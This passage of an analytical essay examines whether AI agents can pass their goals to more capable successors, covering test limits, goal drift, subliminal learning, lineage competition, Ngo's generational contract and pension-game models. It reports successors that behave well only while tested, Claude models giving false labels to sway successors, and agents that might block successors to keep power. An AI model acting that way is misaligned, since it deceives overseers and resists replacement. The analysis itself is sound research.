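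*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, drops the assumption that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Its agent makes mistakes but learns, and under further assumptions its average preference for self-modification shrinks to zero over time. If the result holds up, it makes the theory more realistic. But an average error can tend to zero even if the errors never stop, as it would for an agent that erred only at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If one of those errors meant switching on a successor with the wrong goal, there might be no later rounds in which to learn from it.

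### Testing successors

In practice, a predecessor would probably test candidate successors and switch on one that did well. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this approach. No automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every other proposed update.

Their proof builds a candidate that contains a copy of the check and runs it on itself. The candidate fails at its task if the check accepts it and succeeds if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. Even a randomized check can't keep its chance of error to a third or less on every candidate. Asking only for one good candidate from a list doesn't help either, because the process that generates the list can include a candidate of the same kind.

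This is a worst case, and an ordinary successor would not contain a copy of the test used to vet it. But it may not need one, because a successor that recognises when it is being tested, as some current models do, can behave well until the test is over. Moser and colleagues likewise connect the problem to systems that learn to satisfy their evaluator instead of doing the job.

A check can still be strict enough never to accept a bad candidate, but it will then reject some good ones. The strictest check rejects every candidate, so the agent never builds a successor. Erring in this direction is sensible for an agent with a lot to lose.

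Moser and colleagues also show that an agent regains guarantees if it considers a fixed number of candidates and scores each one over a limited time. It can then test them all and find an improvement whenever there is one. But the guarantee covers only the limited score, and they construct a chain of updates in which that score rises at every step while true performance falls. For example, the archive agent might give each candidate a one-hour test of how many books it can retrieve. Each new generation could raise the score, from 900 to 950 to 990, by spending less effort on repairing disks, and fewer books would survive the century each time.

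Selecting the top scorer makes the problem worse. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a poor guide once somebody optimises for it. The winner among 1,000 candidates probably owes some of its score to luck. It may also have an extreme design for which the test is a poor guide, or be gaming the test on purpose.

One remedy is to select less aggressively. An agent called a quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best tenth of a pool of options that it trusts on average. If the test overrates the pool by 0.1 points on average, it can overrate the quantilizer's choice by at most 1 point on average (0.1 divided by a tenth). But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a quantilizer would have any particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers, so the second handover could lack the protection that the first one had.

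### How small errors compound

Even a reliable method of passing on a goal will probably fail at least once if a line of agents uses it often enough. If each handover keeps the goal intact with probability 0.99, the chance that the goal survives n handovers is 0.99 to the power n, which is about 90% after 10 handovers and 50% after 69. At four replacements a year, 69 handovers would take about 17 years. With a reliability of 0.9, the chance falls below one half at the seventh handover, and with 0.999, at the 693rd.

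This calculation assumes that the handovers are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. That may well be wrong. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the method of passing on goals always works, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw that makes it always fail. Each handover still has a 99% chance of success, but the chance that all of them succeed is also 99%, however many there are.

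More capable successors may also be better at aligning their own successors. If the chance of failure started at 1% and halved with each generation, there would be about a 98% chance that no generation ever failed. But the chance of failure could just as easily grow, because each generation has to vouch for a more capable successor than its predecessor did. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

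Goals can also drift a little with each handover. If each of 100 handovers shifts the goal by one unit in a random direction, the total shift will typically be about 10 units, since most of the changes cancel out. If all the shifts go the same way, the total is 100. If every generation uses the same flawed test, the test shifts the goal in the same direction each time, so it is more dangerous than its error at any single step suggests.

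A line of agents could reduce drift by keeping the first agent on file and comparing each new agent with it, instead of only with the immediate predecessor, much as a copyist does better to work from the original than from the latest copy. But the gap in ability between the first agent and the newest grows with every generation, so the first agent becomes worse at judging whether its distant descendant still shares its goals.

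### Evidence from present AI models

AI models can already pass traits to one another, sometimes without anyone noticing. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The numbers had no visible connection to owls, but the second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Misbehaviour spread between models in a similar way.

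The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models, meaning that their parameters differed before the training in question. Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. If two models begin with the same parameters and one takes a small enough step towards imitating the other's output, the step does not move its parameters away from the other's, whatever the output is about.

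That makes subliminal learning a poor way to secure a succession, because a much stronger successor will often have a new base model, and the effect is unreliable when the base models differ. The researchers also chose the trait, and a fondness for owls is much simpler than a goal that has to guide an agent through unfamiliar situations. The result does suggest that an older model that generates training data for a newer one in its own family might accidentally pass on some of its character, even if the data is filtered.

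Automated research on alignment is closer to what a predecessor would need. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten target alignment failures. This is encouraging for developers who want AI to help make other AI safe, but a predecessor that wanted to preserve itself in its successor would have a harder task. When a failure is already a named target, somebody has decided what counts as failing and can check whether it happens less. The predecessor would have to know its own goals, give all of them to a model stronger than itself, and make sure they survived whatever the model learned later.

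Models may also try to influence their successors. In tests by Lynch and colleagues, some Claude models did this by giving false labels. But the tests don't show that the future models would have ended up with the values those Claude models preferred.

### Lock-in and competition between lineages

If agents solved successor alignment, the goals of whichever agents were powerful at the time could last indefinitely. Humans have never had this option, because children don't inherit their parents' values intact and people die. Successor alignment would end conflict between generations of the same lineage, but not between lineages. For example, an archive-keeping lineage and a paperclip-making lineage with fixed goals would remain rivals for as long as both existed, unless they found a compromise.

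Lock-in may not happen even if it is possible, because checking successors takes time. Suppose two lineages start with 100 servers each. The careful one checks every successor thoroughly and doubles its servers each generation, while the reckless one skips the checks and triples them. After ten generations, the careful lineage has about 102,000 servers and the reckless one has 5.9 million. The careful lineage has kept its goal but holds less than 2% of the total, so in a jungle it would be at its rival's mercy.

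An agent that cares about its goal might even choose to be reckless. If the reckless lineage has a 90% chance of keeping its goal at each handover, the chance that it still has the goal after ten is only 35%. But 35% of 5.9 million servers is an expected 2 million or so, about 20 times what the careful lineage would have. With linear returns, recklessness is better on average whenever the chance per handover is above two-thirds, because the reckless lineage triples its servers each time while the careful one doubles them. With square-root utility, the chance has to be above about 82%. At 90%, an agent would stay careful only if its returns diminished faster than this or its checks made a larger difference.

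This kind of competition most favors agents that don't mind what goals their successors have, so long as the successors are powerful, because they never have to check those goals. A careful agent could copy their methods until it won, then return to its own goals, but this works only if its goals survive the contest, and the fast methods put them at risk. Careful lineages would do better if verifying a successor's goals took few resources, or if one agent grew strong enough to stop the race.

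The better outcome for people depends on whose goals would last. If the first AI to solve successor alignment shared human goals, lock-in would protect those goals from the drift that competition causes. If it had other goals, people would face a series of increasingly powerful agents that never adopted human goals.

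## The proposal that each generation provides for the one before it

A predecessor that can't pass on its goals might still accept a successor with different ones if it could expect the successor to look after it. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI before becoming independent, suggested such a generational contract in two short texts from 2025. One is a reply to a comment on one of his essays, and the other is an informal post that makes the contract part of a wider ideology he calls fractal empowerment. Both are sketches, with only a few sentences on the contract in each.

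### The worry about ever simpler goals

Ngo replied that competing agents can gain power by combining, which is easiest when their goals fit into a formula. For example, a paperclip maker and a staple maker could merge into one agent that gives 60% of the weight to paperclips and 40% to staples. Humans can't do this, because nobody can write down everything that people value. A commenter worried that people, and AIs on their side, would therefore simplify their goals to join the winning coalition or defend themselves against it, probably before they understood what they really wanted.

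Ngo found parallels in existing institutions. Companies merge fairly easily because they come close to having a single goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages helped unite Spain because the royals' interests stood in for the messier interests of their countries. If a small council decided the future of advanced AI, a dictator could bring his country in by taking a seat, while a democracy might be deeply divided over giving its current leader so much power.

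The worry assumes that many agents compete. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Beren Millidge contrasts this "AI polytheism" with "AI monotheism", in which one AI improves itself until it has all the power. That AI would have no competitors, and the outcome would depend entirely on its goals.

Ngo gave three reasons for optimism. First, the universe is big enough to leave plenty of room for deals that benefit everyone. Second, few of the agents alive at any time want simpler goals, so most share an interest in limiting this kind of competition. Third, if every generation faces a destructive conflict with simpler agents still to come, there may be an argument for stronger agents to keep spending some resources on their weaker ancestors' values. Even an agent with a very simple goal might do this. For example, a paperclip maker could set aside 1% of its servers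 for an archive of books without valuing them.

Another participant thought the pressure to simplify was weak, because an AI could follow a simple instruction to keep humans alive and give them resources later, even though the values behind it are complicated. The same participant was less convinced by the argument from the size of the universe, because an agent with linear returns would still want all of it.

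### The argument for the contract

In the post on fractal empowerment, Ngo argues roughly as follows:

1. Every generation, human or AI, wants the next one to treat it well.
2. The agents alive at any time could form a huge number of coalitions, including one of all the new agents against all the old. Which one they choose is to some extent arbitrary.
3. There are many possible futures but only one history, so all the agents have the same history to refer to.
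4. History can therefore serve as a focal point when they decide whom to side with.
5. Coalitions should balance the interests of old and new agents, even when the new ones could win by themselves.

The first premise is plausible for most agents, but an agent that has already achieved its goal may not care how others treat it afterwards. "Well" must cover the older agent's goals, not only its survival.

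*Why we need future generations* discusses what philosophers call ascending indirect reciprocity, in which a generation owes something to the one before it because that generation provided for its own predecessor. State pensions often work this way, with workers paying for retired people who once paid for earlier retired people. Humans fit awkwardly into such a scheme because, as the first generation, they had no predecessor to provide for. They would have to base their claim on something else, such as having built the second generation.

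The statesman Edmund Burke had a broader version of the idea, in which society is a partnership between the past, the present and the future. Dees defends it in *A Partnership for the Ages*, arguing that people are obliged to respect the legacy of the past as well as to leave the world a decent place. But most of the past generations in Burke's partnership are dead, while an older AI may still be running and could start a war if neglected. Ngo's contract is meant in large part to avoid such a war.

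The arbitrariness in the second premise is easiest to see when agents are equally strong. Suppose Old, Middle and New want to divide 100 servers, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. Old and Middle agree to take 50 each. New then offers Old 60 and keeps 40, which both prefer. Middle, who now has nothing, offers New 50 and keeps 50. This can go on forever, because for every division there is another that two of the three prefer. If all three expected one another to stand by the division they had before bargaining, none would find a partner to impose a new one.

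But coalitions aren't always arbitrary. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the agents' power alone determines who survives, so Ngo's focal point makes no difference there. It matters when several outcomes would be stable and the agents have to settle on one.

### How much history settles

Ngo compares his use of history with updateless decision theory. As he reads it, the theory has diverging copies of an agent coordinate by deferring to their last common ancestor. Agents that aren't copies have no such ancestor, and he concedes that their choice of what to defer to is more arbitrary. They may still find something in the past to agree on, as Christians do when they ask what Jesus would do.

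Two AIs from rival companies may have no earlier model in common. They could still both defer to humans, who wrote much of what they learned from, and this would favour the first generation.

It is also unclear which moment in history should count. Suppose Old has 100 servers, Middle arrives with 300 and New arrives with 900. Old held all the servers when it was alone, a quarter of them after Middle arrived, and about 7.7% after New arrived. All three figures are accurate, but Old will prefer the first and New will prefer the last. History is therefore a better guide to who belongs to the coalition than to what each member should get.

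If agents settled on such a rule, they might behave differently before they are replaced. People work and save partly because they expect others to honour their wills. Similarly, an agent that expects its successor to provide for it has more reason to build things that last and less reason to sabotage the successor's development.

### Empowering the weak

Ngo's ideology is "fractal" in that the same pattern repeats at every level of ability, with more capable agents empowering less capable ones, particularly their ancestors. The ancestors form the core of a society that grows outwards as new and more capable agents join. Humans who had not enhanced themselves would be at the centre. He compares them to the "inner child" in psychology, a young and naive part that the rest of a healthy person still cares for.

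The strong would do this partly by helping the weak develop virtues such as integrity and loyalty. Ngo thinks these virtues help weak agents combine into a stronger one that preserves their interests, by making it harder for an enemy to divide and conquer them. He thinks the same virtues would have helped the rest of the world resist European colonisers, and would help humans resist AIs that tried to conquer them.

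Loyalty would also help in the earlier example of four generations, in which the oldest three can expel the newest by 4.75 to 3.375. If the newest persuades the second-oldest to change sides, it wins by 4.875 to 3.25. The second-oldest would refuse if it foresaw that it might be ousted next. Loyalty would lead it to refuse even without that foresight, which is useful when the newcomer is much better at planning and persuasion.

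Ngo thinks that increasing the power of the weak is a more robust way for an AI to help them than making their lives go well. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* had already proposed this approach. It contrasts a dangerous AI, which seeks only its own empowerment, with a friendly one, which seeks only to empower others. Empowerment here includes knowledge, wealth, health and influence.

Ngo doesn't define empowerment, but researchers have measures for it. The usual one is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about what it later observes:

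empowerment = max I(A; O),

where A stands for the actions, O for the later observations and I for the information they share. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Suppose the archive agent can use its servers in eight ways with eight different results. Its empowerment is 3 bits. A successor then seizes the servers but keeps every book safe. By the agent's own standard nothing has got worse, but only one result is now possible, so its empowerment has fallen to zero.

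Ngo prefers empowerment as the standard of altruism for a similar reason. A conqueror can claim to be acting for its victim's good, and the claim may look true for a while, because conquest need not reduce the victim's welfare much at first. But conquest immediately takes away the victim's power, so the claim fails if altruism is judged by empowerment.

His example is the British conquest of India, which he says had relatively little effect on the welfare of most Indians. This is a poor example, because famines killed tens of millions of people under British rule, though historians still argue about how far British policy was to blame. But his argument doesn't depend on the claim about welfare, because Indians lost control of their government whether or not their welfare changed.

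### Objections to empowerment as the standard

One commenter objected that a predator can promise empowerment as easily as welfare. Communist revolutionaries set up a "dictatorship of the proletariat" that was supposed to give way to a society without rulers, but it never did. Ngo himself gives the example of an agent that promises to conquer first and empower others later, but never empowers them.

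Ngo replied that the defence is imperfect but useful. Leaders can often reach the same end while taking less power from people in the meantime, and a society that equated altruism with empowerment would push them to do so. Such pressure would have made the dictatorship of the proletariat harder to set up. A predecessor can also check whether it still controls its servers today more easily than it can check whether a promise about the next decade is sincere.

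This check is less reliable against a much cleverer successor. The successor might persuade the archive agent to choose whichever option the successor prefers, and the check would show no loss because the agent would still have all eight options, and so its 3 bits.

The same commenter pointed out that short-term and long-term power can conflict, as when a parent makes a child do homework or a country conscripts its citizens to fight off a fascist invader. Ngo thinks such cases are fairly uncommon. Parents can raise children with very little coercion or a great deal, and he says the harshest methods often backfire. He also says conscription happens disproportionately in wars fought for the wrong reasons. He offers no data for these impressions.

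Other commenters raised harder cases. A kind adult wouldn't give a working ray gun to a five-year-old who wants to shoot bad guys, and AI tools for designing organisms could let a few people create a pandemic. Empowering some humans in this way would endanger all the others, so a successor that cared about its ancestors would have to refuse them some things. The wider the gap in ability, the more dangers the successor will see that its ancestors don't. It will more often have an honest reason to limit them, but a dishonest successor could use the same dangers as an excuse.

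Taken literally, the standard could also lead an AI to maximise a person's power at the expense of what they want power for. People use power to get things they want, but using it often depletes it, so the AI might have them save money forever and never buy anything. To avoid this, the strong would have to give some weight to what the weak want power for, which makes welfare part of the standard again.

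### Whether the ancestors' values deserve it

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked whether empowering humans would be a good idea. He thinks that human morality is by default a competition for status. People compete over some accidental feature of their culture, and the competition can push it to absurd extremes that feel to them like moral progress. His example is filial piety, the duty to honour one's parents. In China it grew so extreme that people held up as a moral model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent.

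The example resembles Ngo's own proposal, because filial piety also requires the young to provide for the old. The obligations in a generational contract could escalate in the same way if successors competed to show how generously they treated their ancestors. An agreed limit on what each generation owes might prevent this.

Ngo replied that he thinks of empowerment largely as better coordination between subagents, the parts of a person or group that want different things. Extreme morality occurs in an individual when one part seizes control from the others, including those that would rather not lose any flesh. In a group, people follow one another further than most, or perhaps any, of them would choose to go. He expects this drift to shrink a lot when there is less fear and coercion.

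Dai doubted that fear has much to do with it, since people caught up in extreme moralities often seem wholehearted. Ngo thinks this is false. He compares Dai's argument to that of a dictator who points to cheering crowds at a compulsory parade as proof that his country has no internal conflict.

That reply is hard to test if both visible conflict and its absence count as evidence for hidden conflict. Ngo's *well foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds* suggests a partial solution. He argues that repression pushes dissent down to lower levels, into families or private thoughts, but that the dissent still shows in the cost and scale of the apparatus needed to contain it, as in North Korea. On this view, Dai's case would depend on whether extreme filial piety needed heavy social pressure or whether people kept it up when nobody was watching.

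Even if Ngo is right about coercion, empowering ancestors might preserve bad values that they hold sincerely. Charitable foundations raise a similar problem, which Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls the problem of dead-hand control. He notes that much of their power comes from extending an enterprise beyond its founder's life. Unlike a dead founder, an AI ancestor that never dies could keep amending the instructions it leaves.

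The form of the power matters here. Ngo wants coalitions to balance old and new interests, which is compatible with giving ancestors a share of resources but no veto over everyone else. An ancestor with odd values and 1% of the servers can do only limited harm. But values may also need room to change, and this could conflict with empowerment in a more basic way. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarises a talk in which the AI researcher David Abel paired empowerment with plasticity, the degree to which an agent's observations can influence its actions. He proved that no agent can maximise both. A successor that maximised its ancestors' empowerment might therefore leave them less able to learn, although the theorem does not rule out a moderate amount of each.

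### Why a successor would comply

A focal point can help agents choose between stable outcomes, but it can't make an unstable outcome stable. Suppose ten new agents have 100 servers each, and the old agents have 100 in total. Any six or more new agents can seize the old agents' servers and share them, but a smaller group that tries will lose everything. So a new agent should attack only if it expects at least five others to join. If nobody expects an attack, nobody attacks and each new agent keeps its 100 servers, but if everybody expects one, all ten attack and end up with 110 each.

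Ngo's focal point could save the old agents here, since a shared expectation that coalitions respect history would be enough to keep any single new agent from attacking. But all ten would do slightly better if they agreed to attack, and clever agents that can talk to each other may well reach that agreement.

A new agent that is strong enough to win alone doesn't need partners or have to guess what others will do, so it would need some other reason to share. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a new agent is this strong when the growth factor is at least 2.

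An agent's ancestors may not have much to offer it. One commenter expects advanced AI to remove the main incentives that sustain democracy, because rulers will no longer need ordinary people's cooperation to keep the economy running. A commenter in *Scott Garrabrant rejects the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives axiom* is more hopeful that well-coordinated coalitions would detect and destroy power-seeking agents early, but sees no guarantee that these coalitions would respect human values any more than people respect the values of ants.

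When Ngo introduced the contract in his reply, he said that if there is a decision-theoretic argument for spending resources on one's ancestors, even simple agents might act on it. He did not give the argument, and critics doubt that one could protect people from a severely misaligned AI. The first premise doesn't provide the argument either. Every generation may want the next to treat it well, but that doesn't give it a reason to treat the previous generation well.

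His earlier essay *Coalitional agency* tries to connect the two for a single agent that changes over time. Ngo asks what would stop an agent's future self from breaking the commitments it makes now, if the agent breaks those of its past self. He thinks that many agents might converge on keeping such commitments, because self-trust benefits every version of the agent. But he calls this speculative and leaves open whether such a focal point exists. The argument is weaker for separate agents with different goals. Robbing a predecessor doesn't cause an agent's own successor to rob it, unless that successor learns of the theft and treats the agent differently as a result.

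## Whether self-interest can keep such a contract going

A successor that knows how an agent treated its predecessor can treat that agent the same way. Even an agent that cares only about its own goal might then benefit from providing for its predecessor. Economists have studied this possibility in pension schemes.

### The pension game

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the standard model of overlapping generations in 1958. Each person is young in one period and old in the next, so the old live alongside the next generation's young. In the simplest version, only the young have an income, and they can't save any of it. They could support the old, but the old won't live long enough to repay them, so any reward must come from the generation after theirs. Successive AI agents are in a similar position if each is the strongest until the next one arrives and weak from then on.

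Peter Hammond, another economist, used a game of this kind to study pensions in 1975. *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) uses a version in which players stand in an endless line. Each player after the first decides once whether to pay the player before it. Its payoff depends on this decision and the next player's.

| | Next player pays | Next player refuses |
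|---|---|---|
| Player pays | 50 | 15 |
| Player refuses | 70 | 30 |

A player can do better by paying than by refusing, because the next player chooses later and can take that choice into account. If the next player's choice didn't depend on it, refusing would be better, as arming was in the earlier example of two agents. Suppose everybody follows the rule of paying only if all earlier players paid. A player then gets 50 by paying and 30 by refusing, so it pays. The threat to refuse is believable because once somebody has refused, the next player expects nothing from its own successor, so it gets 30 by refusing and only 15 by paying. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger, because a single refusal ends the payments for good.

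If humans are the first generation, they benefit from such a rule without giving anything up, but they can't start it, because the second generation has to make the first sacrifice.

Economists have proved more general results, called folk theorems, which broadly show that players who keep interacting can sustain almost any outcome they all prefer to being punished. In 1986, Jacques Crémer studied this kind of cooperation in organisations whose members come and go. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) showed that players with finite lives can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough.

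These theorems show that cooperation is possible but don't guarantee it. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, since agents who expect all the others to refuse have no reason to cooperate. Ngo's idea that history could serve as a focal point might help agents settle on cooperation, the better equilibrium.

### An endless line and a visible record

The contract fails if everyone knows which player will be last. The last player refuses to pay because nobody will come afterwards to reward it. The player before it foresees this and refuses too, and so on back to the first player. The problem is smaller if the line could end at any time. Suppose each player has a 10% chance of being the last, in which case it gets 40 whatever it does. Under the grim trigger, a player then gets an average of 49 if it pays and 31 if it refuses.

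Players must also be able to see who paid and who had a good reason to refuse. Suppose the rule is that each player copies the one before it, so it punishes a refusal by refusing as well. After a refusal, the next player would get 50 by paying and only 30 by refusing, because its own successor would copy it too. It therefore pays anyway, and the threat of punishment no longer deters refusal.

A better rule is to pay unless an odd number of players immediately before you refused. Suppose Middle refuses to pay Old without an excuse. New then refuses to pay Middle, but the generation after New pays New, because two is an even number of refusals. Middle gets 30 and New gets 70, so punishing a cheat is worthwhile. The rule needs a record that reaches back at least to the last player who paid.

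The grim trigger has another weakness if players can talk. After Middle refuses, every later generation gets 30, although they would all prefer 50. Middle could propose restarting the contract, with New contributing first. New needs a working contract for its own later years, so it may well agree. But then Middle gets 70, and every later generation has a reason to do the same. The odd-number rule is less vulnerable to this, because New would get 70 by punishing Middle and only 50 by agreeing to restart.

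### How fast the generations must grow

Hammond's game leaves out the growth factor, which matters a great deal when each agent is more powerful than the last. The following model is the author's own. Each generation gives its predecessor a share s of its resources and, one period later, hopes to receive the same share of its successor's. A successor arrives and gives this share with probability q. A generation that refuses to give gets nothing from its successor.

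With linear returns, a generation that has R units of resources gives up sR and expects a return worth δ × q × s × gR. It therefore pays only if

δqg ≥ 1.

The share and the generation's size cancel out, so asking for a smaller share doesn't make an unwilling generation pay.

Suppose a generation has 300 servers, the share is 10%, δ is 0.9 and q is 0.5. The generation must give up 30 servers. If g is 3, its successor has 900 servers and would give it 90, which are worth 40.5 after allowing for the delay and the risk. That is 1.35 times what the generation gives up, so it complies. If g is 1.2, the successor has 360 servers and would give it 36, which are worth only 16.2. That is 0.54 times what the generation gives up, so it refuses. It complies only if the growth factor is above about 2.2. If it were 90% sure of receiving the servers, it would need a growth factor of only about 1.23. With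 no growth, it would refuse even if it were certain of receiving them, because it discounts the future.

The same condition applies if the contract only requires each generation to leave its predecessor's property alone. Suppose Old has 100 servers, Middle has 300 and New will have 900. Middle forgoes Old's 100 servers in return for an even chance of keeping its own 300. That chance is worth 135 servers, so the ratio is again 1.35.

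Rapid growth therefore has opposite effects in two of the models. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of coalitions, the older generations are lost once each newcomer is at least twice as powerful as the last. In the present model, rapid growth gives the newcomer a reason to provide for the older generations, as long as it expects a still stronger successor to provide for it in turn.

The model assumes that a generation that refuses gets nothing, which favours the contract. If successors sometimes pay such a generation anyway, with probability r, the condition becomes δ(q − r)g ≥ 1. In the example with a growth factor of 3, an r of 0.2 reduces the ratio from 1.35 to 0.81, below the required 1, so the generation refuses and the contract breaks down.

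### What happens when growth ends

Suppose four generations have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 servers, and everybody knows that all later ones will also have 2,700. After the fourth generation, g is 1 and the ratio is only 0.45, so no later generation pays. The fourth expects nothing from the fifth, so it refuses to pay the third. The third foresees that the fourth won't pay, despite being three times as large, so it refuses to pay the second. The second refuses to pay the first for the same reason, so the contract never starts.

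Uncertainty about when growth will end can keep the contract from unraveling, but only if the risk stays low. If each generation sees a 20% chance that its successor will refuse because growth is about to stop, the ratio falls from 1.35 to 1.08 and the generation still honors the contract. At 30%, the ratio is about 0.95 and it refuses. If everybody can predict that the risk will eventually exceed about 26%, they can also predict that a generation will then refuse, and the contract again unravels from there.

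Resources can't grow by a constant factor for very long, however large the universe is. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and a quantity that starts at one atom and triples at each step passes that number in 168 steps. Agents' skill might keep improving after their resources stop growing, but the rewards under the contract are resources.

### Agents that need the payment

Self-interest can still sustain the contract if returns diminish and a weak agent has no other income. Suppose a generation has 100 servers while it is strong and none while it is weak, and its utility in each period is the square root of its number of servers. There is no growth, δ is 0.9 and q is 0.5. Giving up 10 servers lowers its present utility from 10 to about 9.49, a loss of 0.51. Receiving 10 servers when it is weak adds about 3.16. After discounting for delay and risk, that is worth 1.42 now,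 so the generation gives up the servers. It would agree to a contract that required as many as 56.

An agent like this meets its obligations even without growth, so the contract doesn't break down when growth ends. It would still break down if the agents knew when their line of successors would end.

What an agent can keep once it is weak matters more than the hundred servers it has while strong. If it could keep 50 servers of its own while weak, another 10 would raise its utility only from 7.07 to 7.75. That gain is worth 0.30 now, less than the 0.51 it gives up, so it refuses. If it could keep more than about 20 servers, no transfer would be worthwhile.

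Güth, Offerman and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental study on the crowding-out effect of public transfers*, make the need for support even stronger by multiplying what a player consumes when young by what it consumes when old. A player that consumes 100 and then nothing scores zero, while one that consumes 50 in each period scores 2,500. A compulsory pension that takes 25 from each young player and gives 25 to each old one raises the score without voluntary support from zero to 1,875. Güth and colleagues also point out that even a player that would score zero without support has no reason to support its parent if later players' choices don't depend on what it does.

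Van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1997) found in *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings* that people gradually opted out of transfers between generations when they could save.

An AI agent can save resources only if its successor will leave them alone. The contract is therefore most attractive to an agent that would otherwise lose everything and can achieve much of its goal with few resources. For example, an agent that wants to preserve an archive might need only a few servers to keep the most precious books. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has linear returns, so it would still give up resources under the contract only if growth were fast enough.

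### What people do in the laboratory

In a study published in 2001, Offerman and colleagues had 77 people at Tilburg University play Hammond's game. The payoffs were those in the table above, in Dutch guilders. After each choice there was a 90% chance that another player would join the line. Players could see every earlier choice and wrote down a strategy for every situation they might face.

In theory, everybody could have paid. But in the group given no advice, only 5 of 31 choices were payments, and no player paid after the previous player had paid. Of the 39 people in this group, 28 wrote a strategy of always refusing, and only two wrote anything like a grim trigger.

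Offerman and colleagues gave the other 38 people a recommendation from an earlier participant, which described the grim trigger and explained why following it would be in everybody's interest. This time 11 of 30 choices were payments, although with only four lines of players in each group, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Just over half of the 38 wrote a strategy that made payment depend on what earlier players had done, but 16 still always refused.

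Refusing was also more profitable. In the group with the recommendation, people who refused earned 42.50 guilders on average, compared with 36 for people who paid. The next player paid after 60% of payments, but also after 29% of refusals. At these payoffs, if 29% of refusers are still paid, paying is the better choice only if the player has at least a 76% chance of being paid in return.

The researchers then combined the written strategies in a million simulated lines. With the recommendation, the rate of payment started at 37% but soon fell to 7%, below the 18% in the group that had received no advice. Under a grim trigger, a single refusal leads to further refusals, so the people who always refused caused those who followed the recommendation to refuse too. If the people who followed the recommendation had used the odd-number rule instead, the average would still have been only 23%. If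 42% of generations always refuse, the chance that five in a row include none of them is only about 7%.

People have been more generous in other experiments. Van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1998), in *Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment*, studied a game with a fixed end, in which selfish players should give nothing. According to Güth and colleagues, people gave on average about half of what would have been best for everyone. An earlier paper, *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995), varied whether later generations could see what earlier ones had given. This made little difference to how much people gave. Giving was fairly high overall, including among experienced players.

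In *The Poverty Game and the Pension Game* (1998), van der Heijden and colleagues compared a line of players with a pair who could give to each other. People gave substantial amounts in both games, and more in the line. But how much they gave was unrelated to how much they had received, so they weren't rewarding generosity or punishing meanness.

*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared replacing one member of a two-person organisation at a time with replacing both at once. When membership overlapped, newcomers responded to how earlier members had behaved, which is part of what the theory requires. But the evidence that overlap increased cooperation was weak at best.

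The people in these experiments often gave, but mostly not for the reason the contract depends on. They may have given out of kindness, or because they thought it was right. A successor without such feelings would have to rely on the incentives, which were weak in practice. AI agents might be better than people at working out a conditional strategy and keeping to it, and a new agent could study the records of earlier generations before choosing. But each agent would also have to expect the next to follow the same strategy, and a few agents that never give could spoil that expectation.

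### Agents that can stop the succession or stay strong

Young people can't stop the next generation from growing up, but a powerful AI agent might be able to prevent a successor from being built. In the earlier example, the generation with 300 servers and a growth factor of 3 gives up 30 servers under the contract for a return worth 40.5, a gain of 10.5. If it could prevent any successor, it would keep all 300 servers in the next period, which is worth 270 now. Assuming it would otherwise lose all its servers to its successor, it would rather prevent a successor than join the contract if doing so meant giving up less than about 260 servers.

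Earlier generations can foresee this. Even with a growth factor of 3, an agent provides for its predecessor only if q is at least 0.37. It would therefore refuse if it thought there was more than a 63% chance that its successor would end the line or break the contract.

*Why we need future generations* gives a reason for not ending the line that doesn't depend on a later reward. It argues that people alive today already benefit from people not yet born. Companies invest in research because they expect future customers, and governments borrow because they expect future taxpayers to repay the debt. If people stopped expecting new generations, much of this activity would stop and many workers would lose their jobs, so the living have a reason to look after the unborn. The argument is less persuasive for an AI that doesn't age, because it will be around to use the results of its own investments.

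An agent may also refuse because it expects never to become weak. People who live long enough grow old, but an AI that can keep improving itself might stay ahead of every newcomer. Suppose it sees only a 30% chance that a successor will ever overtake it, and is certain that any such successor would honor the contract. With a δ of 0.9 and a growth factor of 3, the ratio is 0.81, so it refuses, even if its confidence in its future strength later proves misplaced.

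Agents that never die create a further difficulty. In a pension system, old people die and the young stop paying for them. If every AI generation had to give 10% of its resources to each earlier one, the eleventh would have nothing left. Kandori's proof also relies on death. Punishing a cheat can hurt the players who do it, so they need a reward that the cheat doesn't share. In his construction, they reward themselves after the cheat dies. If the cheat is a program that keeps running, they may never get the chance to do this.

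### Whether the successor is watching

People who provide for their elders can encourage their descendants to do the same only if the descendants see it. A woman who neglects her parents in secret has no reason to think her children will neglect her for it. Likewise, if a successor can't tell whether an agent paid its predecessor, it is as likely to pay an agent that refused as one that paid. In the model, q and r are then equal, and the agent gains nothing by paying, whatever the growth factor.

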